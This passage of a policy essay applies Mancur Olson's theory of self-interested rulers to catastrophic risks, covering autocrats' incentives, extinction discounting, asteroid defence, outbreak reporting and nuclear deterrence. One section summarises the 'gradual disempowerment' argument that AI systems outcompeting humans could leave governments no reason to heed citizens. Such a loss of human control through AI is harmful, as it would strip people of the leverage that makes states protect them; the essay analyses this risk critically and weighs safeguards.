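Robinson expects rulers to block development most often where holding power is very profitable, natural resources are plentiful, workers have little education and politics is unstable. Resource income makes power more valuable without raising the return on infrastructure. He thinks this helps explain why many governments in East Asia promoted growth while many in Africa did not. He also argues that explanations based on long horizons or broad interests don't fit the evidence about which regimes promote development.

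Park (2024), in *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship*, drops the same assumption but treats education as the source of the threat to the dictator. His investment creates skilled jobs, so parents pay for more schooling. Educated children are more likely to adopt democratic values and join protests that could remove him. He therefore invests heavily while the country is poor and the middle class is small, then cuts back as the threat grows. Contrary to Olson's prediction, the economy settles at a lower level of development the further ahead he looks, because slow growth lets him stay in power longer.

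South Korea is one of the examples in Park's paper. Its dictator Park Chung-hee pursued efficiency in his early years, but according to the paper, the regime performed worse in every respect after he changed the constitution in 1972 to secure long-term rule. One country is weak evidence, particularly since an oil crisis hit the world economy the following year, but the case does show that a ruler can secure a longer tenure without governing better.

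The objection probably applies to some protections against catastrophic risk more than others. A vaccine stockpile gives protesters no obvious help, so an autocrat who expects to rule for decades still has Olson's reason to pay for it. But honest reporting of outbreaks may require independent scientists and a press free to embarrass the government, so the same autocrat might fund the vaccines and suppress the reporting.

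### Rulers who want more than revenue

Olson assumes that a settled ruler maximises the money left after paying for public goods. In *Are stationary bandits better?*, on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen rejects that assumption for dictators such as Stalin and Mao, who may have been maximising personal power or something more idiosyncratic. Cowen also suspects, in an objection close to Robinson's, that a settled ruler resists liberalisation harder than a roving bandit would because he has more to lose.

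Olson partly anticipated the point about power when he wrote that the main cost of autocrats comes from their appetite for military strength, prestige and territory, with palaces a minor expense. Those ambitions still require revenue, so a conqueror has some reason to keep his economy productive. But a ruler who wants power for its own sake may accept a poorer country if he can control it more tightly. If he wants a larger empire, a long horizon could mean a longer arms build-up. His patience then serves an aim that society may not share, and his tax share is no longer a good measure of how closely his interests match society's.

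### How the danger itself shortens horizons

People and institutions also discount the future because they might not be there to enjoy it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that this creates a problem specific to extinction, because a higher risk of extinction gives people less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing it.

In their model, each person faces a yearly risk of death, m, and humanity as a whole faces a yearly risk of extinction, M. A selfish person does not care which of the two ends their life, and so gives a benefit t years away a weight of

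(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t

Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves has a partial escape. If births replace deaths and the family stays the same size, the risk of individual death drops out and the weight becomes

(1 − M)^t

Children can enjoy benefits that arrive after their parents die, but extinction would leave nobody to enjoy them. Growiec and Prettner therefore conclude that extinction risk makes people impatient however much they care about later generations. The same limit applies to Olson's hereditary kings, whose heirs could collect taxes after a king's death but would die with everyone else in an extinction.

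A benefit 30 years away keeps 97 per cent of its value if the yearly extinction risk is 0.1 per cent, but only about 55 per cent if the risk is 2 per cent. The higher risk affects decisions less when people already discount the future heavily. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future at about 33 per cent a year on average. At that rate, an extra two percentage points would hardly change their choices. For a government that discounts at 2 per cent, the same increase would roughly double the rate.

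Reducing risk now also saves less of the future if the risk in later years is high. Humanity can expect to last about 50 more years if the risk stays at 2 per cent a year, and about 1,000 if it stays at 0.1 per cent. Cutting this year's risk by 0.05 percentage points therefore saves about nine days of humanity's expected future in the first case and six months in the second.

In the one exception Growiec and Prettner allow, people who believe a measure will substantially lower the risk can both support it and become more patient. On the same figures, permanently cutting the yearly risk from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would add about 950 years to humanity's expected future. A lasting solution can be worth a great deal, even though temporary protection looks less worthwhile as the danger rises.

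The paradox is a theoretical result about beliefs, and Growiec and Prettner do not test whether people who fear extinction save or invest less. They suggest that many people ignore the risk because extinction has never happened. If that is right, warnings about extinction may work better when they come with a specific measure that people believe would reduce the risk, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities.

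### What if rulers no longer need people?

In Olson's account, the interests of ruler and ruled match because the ruler needs his subjects, whether or not he cares about them. He protects them because they produce the income he taxes. States have also needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out orders, and enough public consent to govern without constant force.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove that need without a sudden takeover. As *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) summarises the argument, governments and economies respond to people today because people drive economic and social progress. If AI systems outcompete people in nearly every role, growth will depend on machines. Governments will then need citizens' support less and pay less attention to what they want, and people will gradually lose control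 over the state.

Olson's model shows how large the change could be. In a $30 trillion economy where the government takes half of all income, a pandemic that killed a tenth of the population would cost the government about $1.35 trillion a year in revenue if people produced 90 per cent of output. If people produced 5 per cent and machines were unaffected, the loss would be $75 billion. The government's financial interest in preventing the same number of deaths would be 18 times smaller.

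If machines replaced most workers, a longer horizon would not restore a ruler's financial interest in educating people, and it might weaken that interest earlier. Schooling for a young child takes about twenty years to pay off in taxes. A ruler who planned that far ahead and expected machines to replace most workers by then would have a reason to cut education now, while one who planned only five years ahead would not have noticed the problem.

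In Robinson's model, AI income would act much like income from natural resources. It would make power more valuable while adding little to the return from investing in people. *Token Taxes* draws the same comparison with rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from resources such as oil. It argues that these states have less incentive to look after their people because they do not rely on their people's labour.

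The comparison only partly supports the argument. Gulf monarchies spend a good deal of oil money on their citizens, which suggests that a ruler who does not need people's work may still want their consent. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Income that takes few workers to produce does not always lead a government to neglect its citizens, and the institutions a country has before it receives that income seem to matter. But oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, so they are weak evidence about a state in which AI could do that work too.

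*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a type of company through which AI agents could act and hold assets. It responds to the objection that this would speed up human disempowerment by arguing that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A government that must win elections has a reason to care about voters even if it collects no tax from them.

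The strength of that reply depends on what keeps elections in place. Olson thought democracy arose where force and resources were spread so widely that no leader could overpower the rest. In England after 1689, none of the victorious groups was strong enough to rule alone, so they settled for a parliament that included them all. He also warned that people do not overthrow an autocrat merely because they would be better off without him. If AI let a small group run the economy and the army without other people's help, voters might keep their legal rights but lose much of the power that makes leaders respect those rights.

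Another possible safeguard is for people to own the AI systems. Members of Olson's majority tax less and invest more because they earn market income, and dividends could replace wages as a source of that income. But Olson stressed that private property does not exist without a government to enforce it, so the dividends would depend on the state continuing to protect property.

*Token Taxes* argues that governments should tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to help citizens. A token tax would charge for AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. Acting early makes sense because citizens can bargain for more while the state still needs them. But a state that relied on token taxes would also be a rentier state, with AI in place of oil. The tax would help citizens only if they could make sure the money reached them, for instance through a guaranteed payment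 that later governments would find hard to repeal.

People may also keep more bargaining power than the argument implies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment or political unrest could interrupt it. If AI still needed many human workers when that happened, governments would still have Olson's reason to keep them alive and productive.

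## When do states pay to protect the whole world?

In this section, "society" means everyone alive. Olson's ruler protects people because he can tax them, so he has no reason to protect foreigners. But some spending on his own people protects foreigners too. For example, a country that tracks a dangerous asteroid for its own safety also helps protect everyone else. How much protection the world gets this way depends on how many states have to take part and how much it costs them.

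### Why the largest ally pays most

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, thought national interest was enough to explain why the United States bore so much of NATO's cost, and why the alliance never raised the forces that its own members called necessary. Deterring the Soviet Union was a public good for the whole alliance, so each member had a reason to let the others spend. Some observers instead attributed the large American share to moral superiority.

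They imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same costs. Alone, each would buy some defence, and Big Atlantis would buy more because it has more to protect. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis already provides more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys none. The result is less extreme if a country puts part of what the alliance saves it into extra defence, but the larger country still pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit.

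The alliance as a whole also buys too little. Let MB be the benefit to one country of another unit of defence, and MC its cost. A country that pays stops when its own MB equals MC, but the best amount for all N members together is where

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MB_N = MC

Suppose one country receives 40 per cent of the benefit of a defence and six others receive 10 per cent each. Under the rule for partial stakeholders, the large country stops spending when its last dollar produces $2.50 of benefit across the group. Another dollar would bring each small country only 25 cents, so they pay nothing. All seven would gain if they bought more and split the extra cost in proportion to each country's share of the extra benefit. The large country would then pay 40 cents of each additional dollar and would want to keep spending until an additional dollar produced only one dollar of benefit across the group.

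Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on the 14 NATO members that had defence budgets in 1964. Richer countries did tend to spend a larger percentage of their income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49. On their figures, Luxembourg spent 1.7 per cent of its income on defence and the United States spent 9 per cent. The United States had about 60 per cent of the group's income and accounted for about 71 per cent of its military spending. But American forces also served purposes outside NATO, so these figures probably overstate what America spent on its allies' behalf.

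Portugal spent 7.7 per cent, despite having the second-smallest economy, because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. The theory allows for this, since troops that serve a purely national purpose can also strengthen the alliance. Private benefits therefore make up some of the shortfall. Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd conclusion that allies who distrust one another may end up with larger forces.

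### Whose effort counts?

In the NATO model, contributions add up and one ally's soldiers can replace another's, but some kinds of protection work differently. Scott Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts global public goods by whose effort decides the outcome. One country, or a small group, can supply a "single best effort" good for everybody. A "weakest link" good depends on the states that contribute the least. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an aggregate effort, since every country's cuts add to the total. Barrett treats mutual restraint, where states agree not to do something, as a separate problem, which includes nuclear arsenals.

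If nine countries catch every outbreak and a tenth catches none, a disease that starts in the tenth will still escape. The other nine cannot prevent that by spending more on their own laboratories. By contrast, a telescope in one country can find asteroids that threaten any of the ten.

### Asteroids

The United States pays for most of the search for near-Earth objects. About 30,000 were known when NASA published *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, and NASA-funded projects had found more than 98 per cent of them. The number of known near-Earth asteroids passed 40,000 in November 2025, according to EarthSky (2025).

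NASA also carried out the first deflection test. In 2022 its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Europe has sent the Hera probe to document the effects of the crash, as described in ntv's *So versucht die Menschheit, Asteroiden abzuwehren* (2026). The European Space Agency (ESA) is also building its own survey telescopes, called Flyeye, and runs a centre that tracks near-Earth objects.

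America's largest current project is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope. As of October 2026, NASA was still preparing it for launch. The White House wanted to cut NASA's planetary science budget by almost a third for 2026, but its request raised planetary defence funding slightly, from $296.7 million in 2024 to $304.2 million, according to NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). Congress then gave NEO Surveyor alone $300 million, about $34 million more than the request, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For 2027, a House committee proposed $283.7 million for the telescope, the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reported. Congress had not passed the 2027 budget by mid-November 2026, according to Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026).

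The programme's $300 million a year costs each American less than a dollar. If a life is worth $10 million, saving an average of 30 American lives a year would justify that spending. An asteroid impact that killed a tenth of Americans once in a million years would average about 34 American deaths a year, so preventing it would be worth the money even without counting lives saved abroad. This assumes that someone acts on the warning and deflects the asteroid.

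Self-interest gives a state less reason to search for smaller asteroids. The United States covers about 2 per cent of the Earth's surface, so an impact with only regional effects would probably happen somewhere else. But a country that wants to find the few that threaten its own territory has to search for all of them, because nobody knows where an asteroid will land until astronomers have found it and followed its orbit.

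Private benefits helped too, as they did for Portugal. The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* explains that the laboratory that built DART was finishing another spacecraft in 2017 and had no other planetary mission of its own to move on to. DART filled that gap and roughly tripled the budget of NASA's asteroid programme. A project is easier to fund when a laboratory and its workforce support it than when its benefits go to humanity in general.

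Self-interest has led the United States to pay for finding dangerous asteroids, but late. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but authorised no extra money for the work, according to Astronomy's *We still can’t protect Earth from potentially hazardous asteroids*. The NEO Surveyor space telescope should reach that target within 10 to 12 years of starting operations, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). That puts completion in the late 2030s at the earliest. The United States had enough at stake to pay for the search on time, so the delay seems to result more from the weak political reward for prevention than from free-riding by other countries.

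### What 2024 YR4 tested

In December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope spotted an asteroid, 2024 YR4, large enough to destroy a city. On 27 January 2025 its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 passed 1 per cent. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, sent the UN's space office its first formal impact warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimate peaked at about 3 per cent in February, and further observations soon ruled out an impact on Earth.

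Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon. Astronomers had not expected to see it again until 2028, but an international team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might detect it. Observations in those periods showed that it would miss the Moon by more than 20,000 kilometres, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports.

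States shared data on the asteroid 2024 YR4 quickly and openly, but sharing cost them almost nothing, and they never had to decide who would pay to deflect it. The possible impact zone ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia, and missed the United States. If the danger had grown, the United States would have been the country best able to deflect the asteroid but would have had little territory at risk. It might have acted anyway, for the sake of allies, trade or prestige, but the reasoning that justifies an American survey would not have justified an American deflection mission. A failed attempt could also have moved the point of impact from one country to another, which would have given some governments a reason to object.

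No state keeps a deflection spacecraft ready to launch. Under the plan in NASA's 2026 budget request, planetary defence funding would fall to $81 million in 2028, about a quarter of what the DART deflection test cost, after the main spending on NEO Surveyor ends.

### Why a government might hide an outbreak

Unlike finding an asteroid, finding a new disease often harms the country that announces it. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007) open *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* with the SARS epidemic. Health officials in Guangdong reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia to Beijing in November 2002. The following February, an infected doctor from the province spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other people. By May, the disease had reached 7,000 people in 30 countries.

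Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, model outbreak reporting as a signalling game, in which one side has information that the other must infer from the first side's actions. A government receives private evidence of an outbreak, which may be wrong, and decides whether to report it. Other countries then decide whether to send medical help and whether to restrict trade, knowing that silence could mean either no outbreak or a hidden one.

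A simplified version of the government's choice is to report when

A > T − T₀

Here A is the value of the help that a report brings, including the illness it prevents at home. T is the trade the country loses if it reports, and T₀ is the trade it loses to its partners' suspicion if it stays silent. Suppose help is worth $300 million and reporting would cost $1 billion in trade. If silence costs nothing, the government hides the outbreak. If suspicion would cost the country $800 million anyway, reporting costs only $200 million more, so the government reports.

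Sanctions can therefore encourage reporting if they punish suspicious silence, though sanctions that follow a report discourage it. Malani and Laxminarayan also find that better tests may not lead to more reporting. A positive result from a reliable test is more convincing, so trading partners may respond to it more harshly. News stories and other informal sources make hiding an outbreak less useful because they can reveal it anyway.

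The same incentives affect whether a country looks for disease. A government that expects to gain from reporting also gains more from detecting an outbreak early, as Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* explains. One that expects to be punished has a reason to run a poor surveillance system, so that it has no detected outbreaks to hide.

A longer time horizon would help only a little, because the government would still not count the deaths that a warning would prevent abroad.

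Some evidence suggests that governments respond to these incentives. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the Hajj in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination rules, and fewer countries reported cases. After 1996, when a new international scheme began supplying vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, reporting rose among countries that had previously reported none. The number of real outbreaks also changed over those years, so the incentives may explain only part of the changes in reporting.

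### The price South Africa paid for reporting Omicron

South Africa reported a new Covid-19 variant, later named Omicron, to the World Health Organization on 24 November 2021. Within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa, just before the region's summer tourist season. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at detecting variants. Dutch officials then found Omicron in a sample from 19 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. The United States lifted its ban on 31 December, by which time Omicron caused most American cases.

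Each government that imposed a ban could hope to gain a few days to prepare, with little harm to itself. It had no reason to weigh the harm to everyone if another country saw what had happened and withheld the next warning. Restraint in using travel bans is therefore a global public good too.

South Africa reported the variant despite the expected trade loss, so that loss alone does not determine whether a state reports. Its scientists had a strong tradition of publishing quickly, and laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had also found the variant, so secrecy would not have lasted long. A country with weaker laboratories and a government that controls them would face a different choice.

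The countries that benefit from a warning could compensate the country that reports the outbreak. If the warning costs that country $500 million and is worth $10 billion to the others, they could cover its loss and still be $9.5 billion better off. But once they have the warning, they no longer need to pay for it, and each would rather the others paid. A government would therefore be unwise to rely on a promise of compensation unless it was binding before the outbreak began.

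International law does not solve this problem. Under the International Health Regulations, states must already notify the WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and other states must avoid unnecessary restrictions on travel and trade. The regulations impose no penalty for breaking either rule.

### What the Pandemic Agreement tries to exchange

WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Its central bargain concerns samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, which researchers need to develop vaccines. Poorer countries fear that they will share these and then be among the last to receive the resulting products. Article 12 therefore requires fast sharing of pathogens and fair sharing of the benefits "on an equal footing" (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). Participating manufacturers are to aim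 to make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produce them. They are to donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices.

States left the details to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, or PABS, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex. They missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, gave them another year.

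The main dispute is over when companies become legally bound. In December 2025, more than 80 states, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would impose enforceable duties on users as soon as they get access to a pathogen. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that full obligations from the earliest stages of research would slow it down, burden small firms and tempt users to bypass the system. There are now two competing designs, an African one that would let countries keep control of their samples and raw data, and a European one that would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules. Both include binding contracts and identifiers that trace each sample.

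*Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that developing countries pressed for contracts again at the September 2026 round. That round ended without consensus, but *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates saw their positions moving closer. The annex was still unfinished when the next round ended on 13 November. Member states now aim to have it ready for the Assembly in May 2027, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026). The United States, which would be the obvious Big Atlantis in such a scheme, left the WHO in January 2026.

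Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that control over pathogens gives countries much bargaining power, because companies can often obtain the same pathogen elsewhere. The spread of Omicron supports this view, since many countries had their own samples within a week. Love would instead enforce benefit-sharing when governments authorise and buy pandemic products. Companies would find that harder to avoid, but the governments with the most power over large manufacturers are mostly those of rich countries. In a pandemic they would be under pressure to keep doses for their own citizens, so they too would need to make binding commitments to share in advance.

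Even a finished annex would leave part of the reporting problem unsolved. It would offer vaccines and other benefits in return for pathogens, which would raise A in the government's calculation. But it would not pay for cancelled flights or lost exports, which South Africa complained about in 2021.

### When self-interest is enough

A state will pay for a project that protects the whole world out of self-interest if the project is worth more to that state than its full cost and the state can complete it alone. An asteroid survey can meet these conditions because it costs little compared with what a large impact would destroy. A more expensive project may need several countries to share the cost.

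Having several capable states can cause delay. If two of them would each gain from deflecting an asteroid, each may wait for the other to pay. An early push moves an asteroid much further off course than a late one, so if they wait too long, they may be unable to deflect it. Such delay is less likely when one state clearly has the most at stake or already runs the only suitable programme.

When protection depends on the weakest participant, a rich state may benefit from strengthening a poorer one. Suppose a disease laboratory costs $20 million a year, and its warnings are worth $5 million to the host country and $30 million to the United States. The host would not build it, but the United States would gain by paying for it. The host's government would still decide whether to publish the laboratory's findings. It has a selfish reason to publish only if it expects to lose less by reporting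 than by staying silent, and other governments control much of the loss from reporting through their travel and trade rules.

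## Why do states keep weapons that could destroy them too?

Nuclear arsenals are the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that self-interest protects the world. The nine states that own them plan decades ahead, yet these states keep their weapons even though a large nuclear war could destroy any of them. "Society" here means everyone alive, except in comparisons between a state and its own people.

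A state may keep nuclear weapons because it fears conquest more than nuclear war. Suppose a country without them faces a 0.2 per cent chance of conquest each year. With them, it faces no risk of invasion but a 0.05 per cent chance each year of a nuclear war that destroys it. The weapons cut its chance of being conquered or destroyed within 50 years from about 10 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. Over 100 years they cut it from 18 per cent to 5 per cent, so a state that plans further ahead has more reason to keep them.

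The people may be worse off with the weapons, because most people survive a conquest. If conquest would kill 1 per cent of them and nuclear war 80 per cent, the weapons raise expected deaths from 2,000 to 40,000 a year, not counting foreigners. Expected deaths would be the same with or without the weapons if the conquerors killed a fifth of the population, slightly more than the share Poland lost in the Second World War.

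### The case that deterrence serves everyone

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker could not bear. Its defenders point out that great powers fought two world wars in the thirty years before 1945 but have not fought each other openly since American and Chinese troops fought in Korea. Other countries benefit from that peace too. The Second World War killed about 70 million people, many of whom had no say in it. Britain took India into the war without consulting its elected politicians, and the Bengal famine of 1943 killed up to three million people.

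Trade, American power and the memory of two world wars, as well as nuclear weapons, may have contributed to the long peace. Europe's great powers also went more than forty years without fighting each other before 1914, when nuclear weapons did not exist. Deterrence can also protect aggressors. Fear of nuclear war is one reason NATO governments have armed Ukraine but not sent troops to fight Russia.

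A state could still endanger itself by giving up its nuclear weapons while others keep theirs. Ukraine transferred the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. But Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, so it did not give up a working deterrent. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990 and nobody attacked it, though the threats it had feared were already fading.

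The danger of disarming alone gives a state reason to keep some nuclear weapons, but not thousands. China kept at most a few hundred warheads for decades, while the United States and the Soviet Union held tens of thousands. Defenders of large arsenals reply that the United States must also protect its allies and be able to destroy enemy missiles before they are launched.

### Who pays if deterrence fails?

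More than half of the world's people live in countries without nuclear weapons and have no vote on other countries' arsenals. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The physicians' movement IPPNW (2026) addressed the treaty's first Review Conference in New York in December 2026.

Deterrence has come close to failing more than once. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, helped calm him down. In 1983 a Soviet warning system registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he could not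 be certain.

These incidents show that the risk is real, but they don't show how large it is. Somebody stopped each one before it led to war, which could mean that the safeguards work. But if one such incident happened every ten years and one in fifty led to a full-scale war, the risk would be 0.2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent over a century.

### How many people would starve?

Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* (August 2022) reports the best-known estimate of deaths outside the war zone, made by a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, spread around the world and block sunlight for years.

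Xia's team used a climate model to simulate how six amounts of soot would change sunlight, temperature and rainfall, then fed the results into models of fisheries and four major crops. They then calculated how many people each country could feed 1,911 calories a day in the second year after the war if everyone else got nothing. They assumed that countries had used up their food stores and stopped trading food, and that half the grain normally fed to livestock went to people.

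Five of the six scenarios appear below. A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

| War | Weapons | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
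| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, temperatures over farmland would fall by almost 15°C at worst, and the world's crops would yield about 90 per cent fewer calories within three or four years.

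The countries that start a war might not suffer the worst of the cooling. In the scenario where a war between India and Pakistan produces 37 million tonnes of soot, the food available falls by about 5 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Pakistan, but by 60 per cent in the United States and 75 per cent in China. The figures for India and Pakistan leave out the enormous damage from the bombing itself. Even so, the two governments would have little reason to consider most of the deaths they might cause when deciding whether to fight.

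How many people starved after a smaller war would depend largely on what other governments did. If countries shared food evenly, households wasted none and people ate all the crops normally fed to livestock, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. But each exporting country would have a reason to keep its harvest for its own citizens.

### How reliable are the famine estimates?

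Xia's team left out some ways people could adapt, such as building greenhouses, switching to hardier crops or eating seaweed. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and ultraviolet damage, which would make matters worse.

The main dispute is over how much soot would rise high enough to cool the planet for long. In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war with 100 small weapons and found that very little would. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and his colleagues replied that the laboratory had modelled an area with too little to burn and ended its fire simulation too soon. Both sides have commitments that could bias their judgement. Los Alamos designs the weapons, and Robock has won an award for popularising the science of nuclear winter, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"*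 (2026).

In 2021, Congress ordered a study of the environmental effects of nuclear war, according to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025). The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) considers four scenarios, from a single explosion to large exchanges. It traces the effects from the material that burns, to how the smoke rises and spreads, to the consequences for ecosystems and economies, but does not cover radioactive fallout. It finds major uncertainties and missing data at every stage and recommends that American agencies support systematic comparisons of the models. At the study's launch, the Academies called for less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

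A nuclear war could still be dangerous for bystanders. If the largest war put only a fifth as much soot into the upper atmosphere as Xia's team assumed, or 30 million tonnes, the team's figures imply that between 1.4 and 2.1 billion people would still be left without food.

### Does deterrence save more lives than it risks?

The size of the famine matters because deterrence is a bet that the wars it prevents are worse than the one it risks. Let p be the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war, N the number of people it would kill, and W the average number of lives a year that deterrence saves by preventing other wars. Nuclear weapons save lives on balance if

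p × N < W

Suppose they prevent one war as deadly as the Second World War every 50 years. W is then 1.4 million.

| Deaths in a nuclear war | Highest yearly risk at which deterrence saves lives |
|---|---|
| 360 million (no famine) | About 0.4 per cent |
| 2 billion (much less soot than Xia's team assumed) | 0.07 per cent |
| 5 billion (Xia's estimate) | 0.028 per cent |

Toby Ord's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war over a century is equivalent to about 0.05 per cent a year. At that risk, deterrence passes the test in the first two rows and fails in the third. Ord's figure is a personal judgement and W is a guess, so the calculation cannot settle the argument. But it does show that people who ignore the famine could find deterrence worthwhile, while those who accept Xia's estimate could find it reckless. If a nuclear war could also prevent future generations from existing,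 the acceptable risk would be lower still.

Abolishing the weapons would not reduce p to zero either. The economist Thomas Schelling warned that disarmed states would rush to rebuild them in a crisis, and that the first to succeed might be tempted to strike.

### Plans that protect the government first

Continuity of government means keeping a state's leadership functioning during a disaster. During the Cold War, the United States built bunkers for military commanders at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania and for civilian officials at Mount Weather in Virginia. For thirty years it also kept a secret shelter ready for Congress beneath the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia, until *The Washington Post* revealed it in 1992.

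The public received much less. In 1961 President Kennedy obtained about $200 million to find shelter space in existing buildings and stock it with supplies, but the government soon stopped replacing the supplies. In 1982 the Reagan administration asked for $4.2 billion over seven years, largely for plans to evacuate cities, and Congress refused most of it. The federal government now advises people to go inside the nearest solid building and stay there.

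Protecting leaders can help protect everyone else, because an enemy that could destroy the whole government in one strike might be tempted to try. Leaders who can survive and retaliate strengthen deterrence. Some strategists also feared that large public shelters would make an enemy think the United States was preparing to start a war.

Neither argument justifies failing to stockpile food. A year's supply of wheat for every American would cost about $18 billion at $250 a tonne, excluding storage and assuming the purchase did not raise the price. It would not last through a decade of poor harvests, but it would give people time to adapt after a smaller war. Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population and Finland for most of its people, so states that leave their people unprotected do so by choice.

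The plans also affect the incentives of those who make them. A president with a place in a bunker is more likely than the people outside to survive the first days of a war. But the bunker's occupants would eventually have to leave it and govern a country with few people and little food. A state's command system could therefore survive an attack that destroyed almost all of the society it was meant to protect.

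### Why three nuclear powers opposed a scientific panel

On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions, to create an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war (*Nuclear war effects and scientific research*, 2024). France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, China voted for it, and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States did not vote, though it had abstained in an earlier committee vote.

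Scientific advisers to the nuclear ban treaty suggested the study, and Ireland and New Zealand proposed it to the UN. One adviser argued that it would matter most to countries that had done no research of their own and "would be innocent bystanders in any nuclear war", according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). The group, which campaigned for the resolution, says France and Britain reportedly urged other NATO members to vote against it. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were among those that voted in favour.

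In the UK government's *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, Britain's ambassador argued that the world already knew the consequences of nuclear war and that a panel could produce no new evidence. He also called the panel's aims unclear and objected to adding to the UN's costs. France also explained its vote, but Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) does not list Russia among the states that did.

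The gaps that the National Academies found seven months later cast doubt on the claim that there was nothing new to learn. Britain could reply that better estimates would not change its policy, because a war killing one billion people would be as unacceptable as one killing five billion. But if deterrence is meant to save lives, the number of deaths helps determine how much risk is acceptable.

There may also be a political reason for the opposition. In an *Explanation of vote* (2025) on other nuclear resolutions, France told the UN, also on behalf of Britain and the United States, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty remained the foundation for achieving a world without nuclear weapons. The treaty's conferences work by consensus, so any nuclear power can block an agreement there, whereas a majority can outvote it in the General Assembly. Reaching Critical Will concludes that the opponents wanted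 to keep the facts from the public, but the votes alone cannot prove that motive. A vote in favour doesn't prove restraint either, since China supported the panel while expanding its own arsenal.

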